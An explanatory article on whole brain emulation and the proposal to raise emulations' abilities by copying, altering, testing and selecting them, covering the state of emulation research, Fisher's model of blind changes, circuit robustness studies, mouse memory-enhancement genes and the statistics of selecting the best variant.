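# Improving brain emulations by copying, changing and testing them

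## Brain emulation and the proposal to improve it by trial

A brain emulation is a computer program that models one particular brain, cell by cell or in finer detail, and behaves as that brain would. Older writing calls it an upload. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, describes how someone might make one by scanning a brain automatically, decoding the circuitry in the scan, generating a program whose functions correspond one to one with the real brain's, and giving it a physical or virtual body to act through. Nobody has done this for a human, or fully done it even for a worm.

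If anyone ever emulates a human brain, the emulation will be software, and its owners could copy it like any other file. One proposal would use this to make emulations cleverer without knowing how they work. It involves making many copies of one emulation, changing something in each, testing them all, keeping the ones that do best, and repeating the process. But a faithful copy of a person may also be a person, so this may mean experimenting on people, many of whom would be left worse off.

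### Running a brain without understanding it

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target for the same inputs, by whatever internal means. An emulation gives those outputs because it implements the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The difference matters for anyone who wants to alter a copy. They could mimic a drug in an emulation detailed enough to include the receptor it acts on, but not in the diary model, which has no receptors.

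The economist Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagined that people could run a brain emulation before they understood how it worked. They would learn to model small pieces of a brain (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) while remaining ignorant of its larger organisation. Each piece has a limited number of internal states and a limited number of ways to affect its neighbours, so a modeller needs only a good enough rule for how its state changes. People would then take a real brain apart, record each piece's state and connections, and build the whole in a computer. Hanson compared this with porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer can port a program without knowing how it works, provided they know the language it is written in. In the comparison, the rules for neurons are the language, and the organisation that produces thought is the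 program.

The owners of an emulation made this way could read and change every number in it and still not know how the whole works. Hanson thought good enough rules must exist, because physics is local and finite and because brains tolerate small disturbances, but he allowed that they might be hard to find. He also expected that some attempts along the way would get an important detail wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, and that these near-emulations would likely go mad or attempt suicide.

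### How far emulation had got by 2026

To build an emulation, researchers need a map of the wiring (a connectome), recordings of the neurons at work, and a model that fits both. By animal, the figures in Zanichelli and colleagues and in Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, come to roughly this:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring | Recordings of single neurons | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
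| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about ten connectomes | about half the neurons at best | crawling, simple steering by the senses |
| Zebrafish larva | under a million | whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | about 80% of the brain, too slowly to catch every spike | single circuits, some swimming responses |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | complete for a female brain and a male nervous system | tens of thousands | whole-brain models of feeding and grooming |
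| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | up to a million, about 1% | pieces of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimetre, mostly not proofread | tiny samples from patients | feasibility runs with guessed wiring |

Emulation of the worm has progressed slowly, even though biologists published its wiring in 1986. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a model that can crawl but cannot yet follow chemical gradients or learn. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, adds some basic sensing and a realistic zigzag gait.

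Work on the fly has gone better. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modeled the whole fly brain using about the simplest method available, which Mineault (2026) describes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* Each model neuron adds up its inputs until it reaches a threshold and then fires, and all the neurons share the same settings. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses in the connectome, with a plus sign for excitation or a minus sign for inhibition, times one constant for the entire brain, which the researchers found by trial and error. When they switched on the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the wiring to neurons that a real fly needs to start feeding. The result is striking for such a simple model, but it is narrow. As Schons notes, most of the model brain was silent during the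 test, and the model did not fly, learn or court.

In 2026, claims about brain emulation grew faster than the science. The startup Eon Systems announced a fly emulation that drove a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that the brain model followed the 2024 paper and that Eon had not released the new part, which linked the brain to the body. After the Janelia research campus released a male fly connectome that includes the nerve cord, hobbyists posted videos of "flies" playing computer games. Mineault examined the ones whose source code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly in the game Beat Saber had in effect memorised one track.

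In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a mismatched model to show that a model can behave convincingly with the wrong biology inside. They connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The model walked like a fly, but they learned nothing from it about worms or flies. Lifelike behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model is an emulation.

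Schons would require a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, hormones and other modulating chemicals, some non-neuronal cells, and wiring that changes with experience. No existing model has all of these. The last matters most for improvement by trial, because a copy that cannot learn cannot take most of the tests anyone would want to give it. Data are scarce, and so are methods for turning data into a working model, a step that Carboncopies, a group that promotes emulation research, calls "almost non-existent". Computing power is not the obstacle for small brains, since *FPGAFly* (2026) puts a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons on a single programmable chip.

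The nearest thing to a human-scale emulation is a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China. It ran 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120th of natural speed, for about five minutes of brain time, with the wiring extrapolated from a coarse MRI scan. If work on small brains succeeds, Schons guesses that there will be a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars, though he says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. A generic emulation would not reproduce any particular person, but the search for improvements could still start from it if it could think.

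### The loop

Suppose, then, that a working human emulation exists. The search goes like this:

1. Save the emulation's complete state at a chosen moment. This saved state is the original, and nobody alters it.
2. Make many copies of it.
3. Change something in each copy, which turns it into a variant.
4. Run the variants and test them on whatever ability the experimenters want to raise.
5. Keep the best, use it (or several of its rivals together) as the new original, and start again.

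One pass through the steps is called a round. The change in step 3 may be targeted, meaning that the experimenters chose it because something similar, such as a drug or a gene variant, has a known effect in people. It may also be blind, meaning that no theory guided the choice. The later steps are the same either way, and they don't require anyone to know why the winner did better.

Because a variant and an untouched copy start from the same saved state, the comparison between them starts out cleaner than any psychology has had. Both begin with exactly the same memories and mood. In a medical trial, the people who take the drug differ from those who do not in age, health, sleep and many other ways, so researchers need large groups to average out the differences. With emulations, experimenters can run both copies through the same morning, then do it again with a different change. Chance can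 still affect the results once the copies are running.

The loop of copying, changing and testing emulations can succeed only if some changes help, the tests identify the variants that have really improved, and the computing costs less than the improvement is worth. Each of these conditions is open to doubt.

### Where the proposal came from

Hanson described the central method in passing in a 1994 essay, where he applied it to values and did not mention raising ability. The essay argues that a market full of copyable workers would favour those willing to work hard for little, so the values of emulations would evolve quickly. He wrote that they might evolve faster still if someone combined crude modifications, "like the equivalent of neuroactive drugs or even torture", with reruns from identical starting points. He said that he did not advocate such experiments, though he thought someone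 somewhere would probably try them if they worked, and he suspected that the ordinary variety of human values would make them unnecessary. Elsewhere in the essay he expected people's limited understanding of the brain to keep minds much as they were, and this doubt about crude changes is in some tension with the passage on reruns.

Discussion turned to improving emulations' abilities with *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010), a short paper for the Singularity Institute, a Californian research group. Shulman asked what groups of related emulations could do that others could not, if their members would accept deletion for the good of the group. Such a group could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them, build the template for the next generation from those that did best, and delete the rest to free the hardware. It could also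 alter the software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expected most such alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill and a few to make them more productive. Later discussion tends to omit his point that some improvements might work only in the emulation that yielded them, because they exploit its quirks, while others would carry over to unrelated emulations. The larger the share of gains that work only in one emulation, the further a single much-copied lineage pulls ahead of everyone else.

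Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, adapted Shulman's loop so that a digital mind runs it, experimenting on copies of itself. To redesign itself directly, a mind must understand its own architecture, and Sotala noted that this may be harder for uploads than for an artificial intelligence that engineers designed to be readable. Experimenting on copies offers a way to improve without that understanding. Because a change might do harm that shows only later, he wanted long and intensive tests for every copy.

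In later online discussions, people described the loop as an evolutionary algorithm, a search that mimics natural selection, and tied it to the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement makes the next one easier to find. One worry about this version was that variants might come to care about different things from the original. Another was that the search might be very slow in subjective time (time as the emulation experiences it), since a mind has to work on hard problems for a while before anyone can tell how good it is.

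Shulman sketches the loop in a paragraph and Sotala in a few sentences. Neither passage includes an estimate of what share of changes would help, by how much, or over how many rounds.

### Would an emulation really be opaque?

All of this assumes that an emulation could run before anyone understood it. There is a serious case against that assumption, starting with how strange the parts of a brain are. Hanson's picture works best if the brain has only a few kinds of unit, which scientists can characterise one at a time and then assemble by the billion. But the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, has junctions that join three neurons instead of the usual two, and one of the three sends signals from branches that usually receive them. Many receptors set off chains of chemical events, rather than just opening a channel in the cell's membrane, and these can alter the cell's gene activity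 or its rules for learning, sometimes for a long time. An animal that eats something and falls ill hours later will avoid that food, so some of its cells must hold a trace of the meal for hours. An experimenter who assumes that a neuron responds only to the last few seconds will collect data that make no sense. If the brain has about as many peculiar parts as it has functions, cataloguing the parts would be no quicker than working out the functions.

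Debugging is even harder. If a modeller puts all the parts together and gets the wrong behaviour, it is hard to see how they could find the missing detail without knowing what each part is for. For example, physiologists could observe that the neurons that release the hormone oxytocin during suckling fire together every few minutes, and that each burst triggers the release of milk. They still took decades to derive the bursts from the properties of single cells, even though they knew what result they were looking for.

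If this is right, whoever first gets a human emulation running will already have reverse-engineered much of the brain. They will know roughly how it learns and what its drives do. They could deliberately give the emulation more cortex or swap one drive for another, so they would have little reason to make changes blindly.

The reply is that emulating a brain requires modelling its neurons but not explaining thought. The fly model built by Shiu and colleagues is some evidence for this. They gave it the wiring and a single constant, with no theory of feeding, and it reproduced the start of feeding. However, flies are a favourable case. Mineault points out that their brains vary little between individuals and that the wiring drives function, whereas in the mammalian cortex a good deal depends on learning.

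The reply is stronger on debugging than it first looks, because modellers can find errors without waiting for the whole emulated animal to misbehave. They can compare each model neuron with recordings of the real one, including how it responds when an experimenter stimulates its neighbours, and adjust the model until the two match. This requires data about the cell, but not a view about its purpose. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a worm study that measured how signals pass between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not follow the wiring, because cells also signal chemically outside their synapses. This suggests that a wiring diagram alone is not enough, though more measurements of this kind might correct the errors.

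Nobody can measure a mammal's brain that way, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of every neuron in one to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future. They propose to learn in small animals how structure predicts function, then apply the lesson to larger brains. This may work, but nobody has shown that it does, even in the worm. Pessimists cite the worm as proof that assembling an emulation without understanding the brain fails. Schons answers that the worm's constant writhing has kept researchers from recording more than half its neurons, so they have never had the data for a fair attempt. He seems right, so the worm is weak evidence for either side until someone gets the recordings.

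An emulation could also be partly opaque. A team might understand hunger, sleep and the milk reflex and still have no idea how a mathematician's brain finds a proof. Even if they fully understood how the cortex learns, they would not know what a particular cortex had learned. Reverse engineering would therefore probably reduce the scope for blind changes without eliminating it. A weaker version of the proposal's premise would still hold, because some of the emulation would be opaque, quite possibly including the parts that matter most for ability.

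The brain might not stay opaque for long. Hanson expected the era of uploads to end when people learned enough about the brain's larger organisation to modify it substantially, or when human-level artificial intelligence became available at a competitive price. An emulation would be very useful for studying that organisation, since its owners could stop it, read any cell, change one thing and run it again. Each round of blind search would produce many such observations. Hanson thought the era could still feel long to the emulations if they ran much faster than people do.

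## What can be changed in a copy, and how often a blind change helps

Most of the numbers stored in an emulation would each describe a single synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, and nobody could say what the number for a particular synapse should be. A few numbers would affect the whole brain. How often a change helps depends heavily on which kind of number is changed and on whether anyone had a reason for the change.

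### What there is to change

The counts below are order-of-magnitude guesses for a human brain. They would be higher for an emulation with more biological detail.

| Kind of change | Example | Number of settings | Nearest thing in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global settings | how easily all neurons fire, how fast all synapses learn | dozens | some drugs |
| Properties of a region | strength of inhibition in one area of cortex | thousands | neurosurgery, brain stimulation |
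| Properties of a cell type | how many receptors of one kind the cells carry | tens of thousands | most drugs, some genetic changes |
| Single synapses | strength of one connection | 100 trillion or more | none |
| Added or removed tissue | an extra patch of cortex | no fixed limit | neurosurgery, for removal only |
| Training | a different way of teaching mathematics | none in the brain itself | education |

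The middle rows come from multiplication. Anatomists divide the human brain into a few hundred regions, and atlases of gene activity sort its cells into a few thousand types. A fairly detailed model neuron has around ten adjustable properties, so a few thousand types give tens of thousands of settings. The constant that scales every connection in the fly model by Shiu and colleagues is an example of a global setting.

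Shulman's examples (drugs, neurosurgery, genetic changes and education) all fit in the table. A drug reaches every cell that carries the right receptor, so mimicking one means changing a property of several cell types or of the whole brain. The imitation could have fewer side effects than the drug, because an emulation has no liver to damage and the experimenters could confine the effect to one receptor in one place. Neurosurgery changes a region. In an emulation it would leave no scar, and the surgeons could go back to the saved original if they disliked the result.

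Genetic changes are harder to make. Many of the gene variants that affect ability presumably do so while the brain is growing, so switching such a gene to its better version in an emulation scanned from an adult would leave the wiring as it was. To get the benefit, someone would have to work out how the brain would have grown with the better version and edit huge numbers of synapses to match. Only the effects of genes that are still active in the adult brain, such as those for receptors, would be easy to mimic.

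Medicine has no equivalent to adding brain tissue. An emulation has no skull to limit its size, but a new patch of cortex would start without useful connections and would have to form them through learning. Removing tissue is simpler. Hanson has suggested that owners could gain a lot by discarding the parts of an emulation that its job does not require, though this would mostly save computing rather than make the emulation cleverer.

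Training changes synapses through the brain's own learning rules, without direct edits by the experimenters. The original brain used those rules throughout its life, so they are unlikely to drive a copy mad. Training is also the only method in the table with a long record of improving people's abilities.

Any of the changes to the brain itself could be blind or targeted. Raising dopamine throughout a variant because a stimulant does the same in people is targeted, while multiplying the dopamine level by a random number is blind. Many changes fall in between. For example, an experimenter might know that a certain receptor affects memory but not whether to increase or decrease it, and would then have a reason for choosing the receptor but would be guessing the direction of the change.

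### The odds for a blind change

In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), the biologist Ronald Fisher worked out the odds that a random mutation will help an organism. The same geometry applies to random changes to a brain.

We can represent the original as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each trait that matters independently. The best possible combination of traits, the optimum, is at a distance d from the original. A blind change moves a copy a distance r from the original in a random direction, and it helps if the copy ends up closer to the optimum than the original is.

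With many dimensions, most of a random move goes sideways. A sideways move takes the point slightly further from the optimum, just as walking in a straight line along the edge of a round pond takes the walker away from its centre. To make up for this, the part of the move that points at the optimum must be larger than r²/2d. In a random direction that part averages zero, and its typical size is r/√n. When n is large it follows the normal distribution (the bell curve) closely. Dividing the required size by the typical size gives r√n/2d, so the chance that a blind change helps is

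1 − Φ(r√n/2d),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that n = 100 traits matter, the optimum is at a distance of d = 1, and the change has a size of r = 0.2. Then r√n/2d is 0.2 × 10 / 2 = 1, and the change has about a 16% chance of helping. If 900 traits matter instead, r√n/2d triples to 3, and the chance falls to about 0.1%, or one in 740.

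The experimenters could restore the 16% chance of improvement by making the change a third as large. With very small changes the chance approaches 50% whatever n is, because a tiny step is almost equally likely to go towards the optimum or away from it. But tiny steps bring tiny gains, so this doesn't make blind changes a good bet. If the experimenters keep only the changes that help, and always choose the size with the largest average gain, about 27% of their changes will help and the average attempt will close roughly 0.2/n of the distance to the optimum. That is 0.2% of the distance with 100 traits and 0.002% with 10,000. These figures assume that the experimenters can tell which changes helped, and with gains this small they often could not.

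The n in the formula is the number of traits that matter, which need not be the number of settings in the table. Turning a single global dial moves the original along one line through the space, even if many traits change at once. Unless the dial is already at its best position, a small enough turn in one of the two directions will help, so the experimenters can try both and be fairly sure of a gain. The gain is usually small, because one line rarely passes near the optimum. If the line runs in a random direction, finding the best point on it closes on average about 1/(2n) of the distance, or half a percent with 100 traits. Dials are therefore easy to improve, but the possible gains from them soon run out. With synapses there is practically always more to improve, but doing so blindly is very hard.

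The formula does not apply to targeted changes, because their direction is not random. Even a rough idea of the right direction helps a lot. A change that points within 60 degrees of the optimum will help at any size up to the distance d, no matter how many traits there are. With 100 traits, a typical random change that happens to point the right way is about 84 degrees off, and it stops helping beyond a size of about a fifth of d. This is the main mathematical reason to begin with drugs and gene variants whose effects are already documented.

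Fisher's model is crude. It assumes that there is a single optimum, that all traits are equally important, and that every change makes a difference. Brains probably violate all three assumptions. The model still shows that how often a blind change helps depends on how large the change is, how many things have to stay right at once, and how far the original is from the optimum. Disagreements about blind changes to brains are mostly about one of these three factors.

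### Fragile or robust

In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about an economy of emulations, Hanson expected evolutionary search on emulations to achieve little, because random changes easily damage brains and people would not understand brains well enough to choose useful changes deliberately. He reportedly held this prediction loosely, but he was surer that any gains would make little difference to how a society of emulations worked.

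The usual reply is that brains are tougher than this. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy, mostly in children, many of whom go on to talk, walk and attend school. Other people live ordinary lives with damaged or unusually shaped brains. There are also reports that weak electric currents applied through the scalp improve performance at narrow tasks, even though they disturb the brain rather crudely.

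The case of the missing hemisphere shows that a brain can lose a great deal and still work, but not that the loss improves it. The patients also recover by relearning, often over years, using a remaining hemisphere whose cells are unaltered. A blind change to a cell type would alter every cell of that type in the brain and leave no intact part to take over. Brain stimulation is more relevant because it is used to seek gains, but the results are mixed. Experimenters also choose where to put the electrodes based on what they know about the area underneath, so stimulation is closer to a targeted change.

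Toughness does matter to the search in another way, because if most variants still function, the experimenters can test them and try larger changes. They would learn very little from each batch if most variants stopped working or went mad.

The best evidence on how much change a circuit can take comes from a very small one in crustaceans, part of the cluster of neurons that drives the rhythmic movements of the stomach. It produces a repeating pattern in which three kinds of neuron fire in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) modelled this circuit with three neurons and seven synapses. They used five or six versions of each neuron and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to a level that almost completely controls the receiving cell. They then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

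About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. For a stricter test, the researchers measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 real lobsters, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. About 2.2% of the circuits, or 452,516, fell within the normal range on all 15. These circuits had little else in common. Every combination of neuron versions appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from lowest to highest. The seventh almost always had to be weak, as it is in the animal. Even among circuits whose rhythms matched to within 10% on every feature, most synapses varied across the whole range.

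For a circuit put together at random, 2.2% is a high success rate. It suggests that the good settings form a large, stretched-out region rather than a single point, so an experimenter could move the settings a long way in some directions without doing harm. Fisher's model leaves this out, and to that extent it overstates the danger of blind changes. The omission doesn't make the model understate how often blind changes help, because a change that leaves the rhythm as it was doesn't improve it. Prinz and colleagues point out that a real circuit has to keep working while various chemicals alter its cells, which might rule out many of the settings that passed.

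Their experiment built circuits from scratch, whereas a search on emulations would start with a working brain and disturb it. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes a test of that kind on a later version of the same model. The researchers started from 100 circuits that all produced a normal rhythm with very different settings. In one set of runs they altered the 27 numbers that describe the cells (nine electrical currents in each of three neurons), and in another the seven that describe the synapses. They changed every number in the set by its own random amount, and widened the range of changes step by step until a number could fall to zero or double. They used a program trained on 1,200 hand-labelled recordings to judge whether the rhythm was still normal.

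As the changes grew, fewer circuits kept their rhythm, and in all 100 circuits this happened at smaller changes to the cells than to the synapses. Part of the difference may come from changing 27 numbers at once in the cells but only seven in the synapses. But when the researchers mapped two of the circuits by varying just two settings at a time, the synapses still tolerated larger changes. This suggests that synapses may be a safer place than cell types to start making blind changes to an emulation, although the researchers warn that cortex might behave differently, since all the synapses in this circuit are inhibitory and many in cortex are excitatory.

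In the maps, the region of good settings also had a complicated shape that differed from one circuit to the next, so a change that had little effect on one circuit could break another with the same rhythm. If this is also true of human brains, it will be hard to predict from one emulation what a change will do to another. The finding also gives some support to Shulman's suggestion that certain improvements might work only in the emulation where someone found them.

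Neither study could have found an improvement, because both tested only whether the rhythm was normal. Results from three neurons may also not carry over to a brain of 86 billion, where a change to a common cell type has to leave a great many circuits working at once. If a brain had 100 circuits that all had to work, and each independently had a 99% chance of surviving a given change, the whole brain would survive it only 37% of the time. This calculation uses invented numbers and ignores the spare capacity of real brains, but it shows how a brain could be fragile even if each of its circuits is robust. Hanson wrote in 1994 that brains tolerate small disturbances, which is compatible with his later pessimism if the disturbances big enough to matter are also big enough to break something.

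### Why evolution has not already done it

Pessimists also make an argument about the distance d. Natural selection has worked on brains for hundreds of millions of years, so any simple change that made a brain work better should have spread long ago. The simple changes that remain probably make it worse.

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned this into a test for any proposed enhancement, which they called the evolutionary optimality challenge. If the change would really be an improvement, they asked, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" A good answer justifies more confidence in the proposal, and they described three kinds. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) revised the scheme in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*. Both works are about drugs and genes in living people, and the answers are rather different for an emulation.

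One possible answer is that the trade-offs have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. For most of human history food was scarce, so a brain that used more energy could be a disadvantage even if it worked better. The birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that changes which increase ability but require more calories are promising now that food is plentiful.

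This answer is much stronger for emulations, because they do not eat and were not born. Hard thinking lowers blood glucose by about 5%, and people do better on demanding tasks when researchers raise it. If an emulation is detailed enough to include the cells' energy supply, its owners could make an easy targeted change and give every cell as much glucose and oxygen as it can use. Emulations do need computing power, but the things that take a lot of computing are different from those that take a lot of energy in a brain.

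It is hard to know which features of the brain exist to save energy. Sleep saves energy, and an owner might like an emulation that never slept. But sleep also has other functions, which scientists understand poorly, and a variant without it might malfunction after a few days. Bostrom and colleagues urge caution about stimulants such as modafinil for the same reason.

Another answer is that people value different traits from those that helped their ancestors leave descendants. There has been little selection specifically for mathematics or reading. A change that improved someone's handling of symbols but weakened their sense of smell would have been harmful overall on the savannah, but it would be very useful to an emulation that works as an engineer. Methylphenidate and amphetamine seem to have a similar mix of effects, since they help people concentrate for long periods but make it harder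 to stay in a looser, more watchful state of mind. In Fisher's terms, the experimenters are aiming at a different optimum from the one natural selection was approaching, so the distance d is larger and a change of a given size is more likely to help. This answer works better the narrower the desired skill, and less well for general good sense, which was presumably useful to everyone's ancestors.

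The remaining answer is that evolution could not make the change, or has not had time to. It cannot produce some things at all, such as silicon chips. In other cases, every small change lowers fitness, even if a larger change would raise it. The appendix may be an example. People might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix gets infected more often, so selection cannot gradually remove it. Beneficial mutations can also take a long time to spread. One that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations to go from one in 10,000 of the gene pool to half of it, which is over 200,000 years for humans.

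Blind changes are more useful in some of these cases than in others. A human engineer can get past an obstacle like the appendix by planning several changes and making them together. A blind search in small steps will tend to get stuck where natural selection did, because it can't get past a first step that makes things worse either. It also won't find a way to wire in a silicon chip. It is better suited to cases where natural selection has lacked time. There could be many improvements too slight or too recent to have spread through the population, and a search in small steps is a reasonable way to look for them, provided that the tests can detect such slight gains.

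Differences between people are another reason to doubt that an emulation would be close to the best possible brain. Natural selection acts on populations, and any one person carries slightly harmful gene variants and the results of accidents during growth. Some people are far better than others at mathematics, at remembering names or at working through a long day. Unless the person scanned was the best at everything, some ordinary human brains would already be better than the emulation at something. Owners will probably scan very able people, which leaves less room for improvement, but there would still be some. The optimality argument is therefore a good reason to expect no large, easy, general improvement, but a weaker reason to expect no improvement at all.

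### Single changes that improved learning

Mouse genetics offers some evidence on how often a blind change helps. For decades researchers have deleted genes in mice, or added extra copies, and tested how the animals learn. In the most common tests a mouse has to remember where a platform is hidden under water, or in which box it got an electric shock. Most of the changes made learning worse. Still, *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* (Lee, 2014) lists 47 altered lines of mice that did better than normal on at least one memory test.

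The best known of these lines has extra NR2B, a component of the NMDA receptor. This receptor opens only when a signal arrives from another neuron while the receiving cell is already active. Calcium then flows in, and the synapse becomes stronger. Receptors that contain NR2B stay open for longer and can let in more calcium, but the brain makes less NR2B as an animal grows up. *Genetic enhancement of learning and memory in mice* (1999) raised NR2B levels in the forebrain. As Lee recounts, the mice beat their ordinary littermates in the water maze, remembered shocks better, and were quicker to learn that a signal no longer meant a shock. The advantage lasted into old age, and a similar change worked in rats.

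In an emulation that modelled these receptors, the equivalent would be a targeted change to one property of some cell types, based on a theory about how synapses strengthen. Most of the 47 lines are like this, at least loosely, and in nearly all of those that anyone had checked, the synapses strengthened more readily than usual. Nobody knows whether the same alteration would help people reason better, and remembering a platform is very different from proving a theorem.

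Of the 47 lines, 26 have lost a gene rather than gained one. This makes more sense if many genes limit learning than if brains are delicate machines, and several of the deleted genes do seem to limit it, for example by reducing the activity of neurons. That is a puzzle for the optimality argument, because mutations that break a gene are among the most common, so natural selection must have had many chances to remove these genes. Most likely they do something useful for a wild mouse that a water maze does not measure. Whether that would matter to an emulation depends on what the use is, which is unknown for most of these genes.

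Some results show how easily a good change can become a bad one. The protein p25 improved learning when researchers switched it on briefly, but damaged it when they left it on. Mice without the potassium channel BEC1 had better memories, while mice with too much of it had worse ones. Mice without the gene *Gcn2* did better in the water maze after a little training, but were worse at remembering where they had received a shock. In another line of mice, an overactive signalling protein in neurons improved memory, but a second mutation, which had no measurable effect by itself, removed the improvement. An experimenter who tested a change at only one dose, or in only one emulation, could easily misjudge it.

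Lee's list can't give a success rate because it doesn't include the total number of altered lines that laboratories tested. With made-up totals of 1,000 and 5,000 lines, 47 successes would be about 5% and 1%. The true rate is also uncertain because laboratories are more likely to publish results about clever mice than ordinary ones, and they choose genes that they already suspect of affecting memory. A blind change to a random gene would probably succeed less often than any rate estimated from the list.

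A few cases come closer to being blind, because the researchers were not looking for an improvement. *Cerebellar acceleration of learning in an evidence-accumulation task* describes mice that lacked the gene *Tsc1* in their Purkinje cells, a type of cell in the cerebellum. These mice have fewer Purkinje cells than normal and behave in ways that resemble autism, and the researchers were using them to study a disorder. To the researchers' surprise, the mice finished training on a decision task in a median of 3,211 trials, against 5,106 for their normal littermates. With only eight altered mice and 23 normal ones, the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

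Mice without the gene *Dlg3* also have both gains and losses. According to *Psychopathology and cognitive performance in individuals with membrane-associated guanylate kinase mutations*, they are worse than normal at some kinds of spatial learning, but they learn to choose between two options faster and do better on a test of visual attention. These two cases are better evidence for the optimists than cases of people living with half a brain, because in each of them damage made an animal better at something. They also suggest that a typical success from blind search might be a variant that is quicker at one task but worse off in other ways.

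There are possible human examples too, but they are harder to interpret. People with faults in both copies of the gene *CRB1* gradually lose their sight. *Enhanced Learning and Memory in Patients with CRB1 Retinopathy* reports that a group of them scored above the general population on every memory test, and did better at immediate and delayed recall than patients whose blindness had other genetic causes. The faulty gene might improve memory. But losing sight early also reorganises the brain and makes people rely on memory more, and the patients with other forms of blindness also scored above average on some of the memory tests. The researchers compared the groups carefully but could not tell which explanation was right. With an emulation of a sighted person, someone could make the same genetic change in one copy, leave its vision alone, and see whether its memory improved. If the gene affects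 memory only while the brain is developing, this experiment would find nothing and leave the question open.

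## Testing the copies and picking the best

If only a few changes in a hundred help, the search depends on how well the experimenters can recognise those few. Helpful changes are hard to recognise in people. Suppose a drug raises IQ scores by 2 points. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so about two-thirds of people score within 15 points of the average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drug's effect at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 880 people who take it and 880 who don't. They could instead test the same people before and after taking the drug, but people tend to do better the second time they take a test, even without a drug.

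### The original as a control

A variant and an untouched copy share the same past, so neither has had more practice. Any difference between their scores comes either from the change or from luck during the run. If luck gives the scores a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure), the experimenters could detect the same 2-point effect with about 35 runs of each.

Luck would affect scores even if the emulation were a completely deterministic program. Two untouched copies with the same inputs and random numbers would then give identical answers, but a variant's thoughts would soon diverge from the original's, and whether it spotted the trick in a puzzle would depend partly on luck. The experimenters can measure the effect of luck by running many untouched copies with different random numbers. These copies all have the same ability, so the spread in their scores is due to luck. Psychologists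 can only estimate this spread for a person, because nobody can take the same test twice without remembering the first time.

The experimenters can also use the untouched copies to estimate the test's reliability, the share of the variation in the variants' scores that reflects real differences between them. Suppose the variants' scores have a standard deviation of 7.1 points and the untouched copies' scores 5.1. Squaring these gives variances of about 50 and 26, so luck accounts for about half of the variation among the variants, and the reliability is about 0.5. Its square root, about 0.7, is the correlation between the scores and whatever the test measures. Test accuracy is the correlation between a variant's score and the ability the experimenters want to raise. It is also about 0.7 if the test measures that ability. If the test measures something a bit different, its accuracy is lower,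 and running more untouched copies won't show by how much.

The control is exact only for the original's state when it was saved. Shulman notes that people's productivity varies greatly with fatigue, boredom and recent distractions, and suggests saving emulations at their peak. If the experimenters saved a tired original, they might pick a variant that did better only because it felt more awake, and the change wouldn't help a rested copy. They can guard against this by repeating the comparison with copies saved at several different moments.

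### The gain from one round

Suppose the experimenters make n variants, test each one once and keep the top scorer. On average, its true gain over the original is

μ + i × r × σ,

where μ is the average effect of a change, σ is the standard deviation of the effects, r is the test accuracy and i is the selection intensity, which is how far the top scorer stands above the average score, in standard deviations. If effects and luck both follow the normal distribution, i is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. This is about 1.5 for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. The factor r is there because some of the top scorer's lead is luck.

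Suppose that blind changes lower scores on an IQ-like scale by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Both numbers are made up, since nobody knows the distribution of effects in a real brain. Only about 2% of the variants would then be better than the original. With a perfect test, the best of 1,000 would beat the original by −10 + 3.24 × 5, or about 6 points, and the best of a million by about 14. With a test accuracy of 0.7, the gains would fall to about 1 and 7. With an accuracy of 0.4, even the top scorer among a million would on average be slightly worse than the original, so the experimenters should keep the original.

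The gain rises in proportion to accuracy but very slowly with the number of variants. After 1,000 variants, the next one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the best so far, and if it is, it will probably beat the previous best by only a little. At an accuracy of 0.7, going from 1,000 variants to a million adds less than 6 points but takes 1,000 times as much testing.

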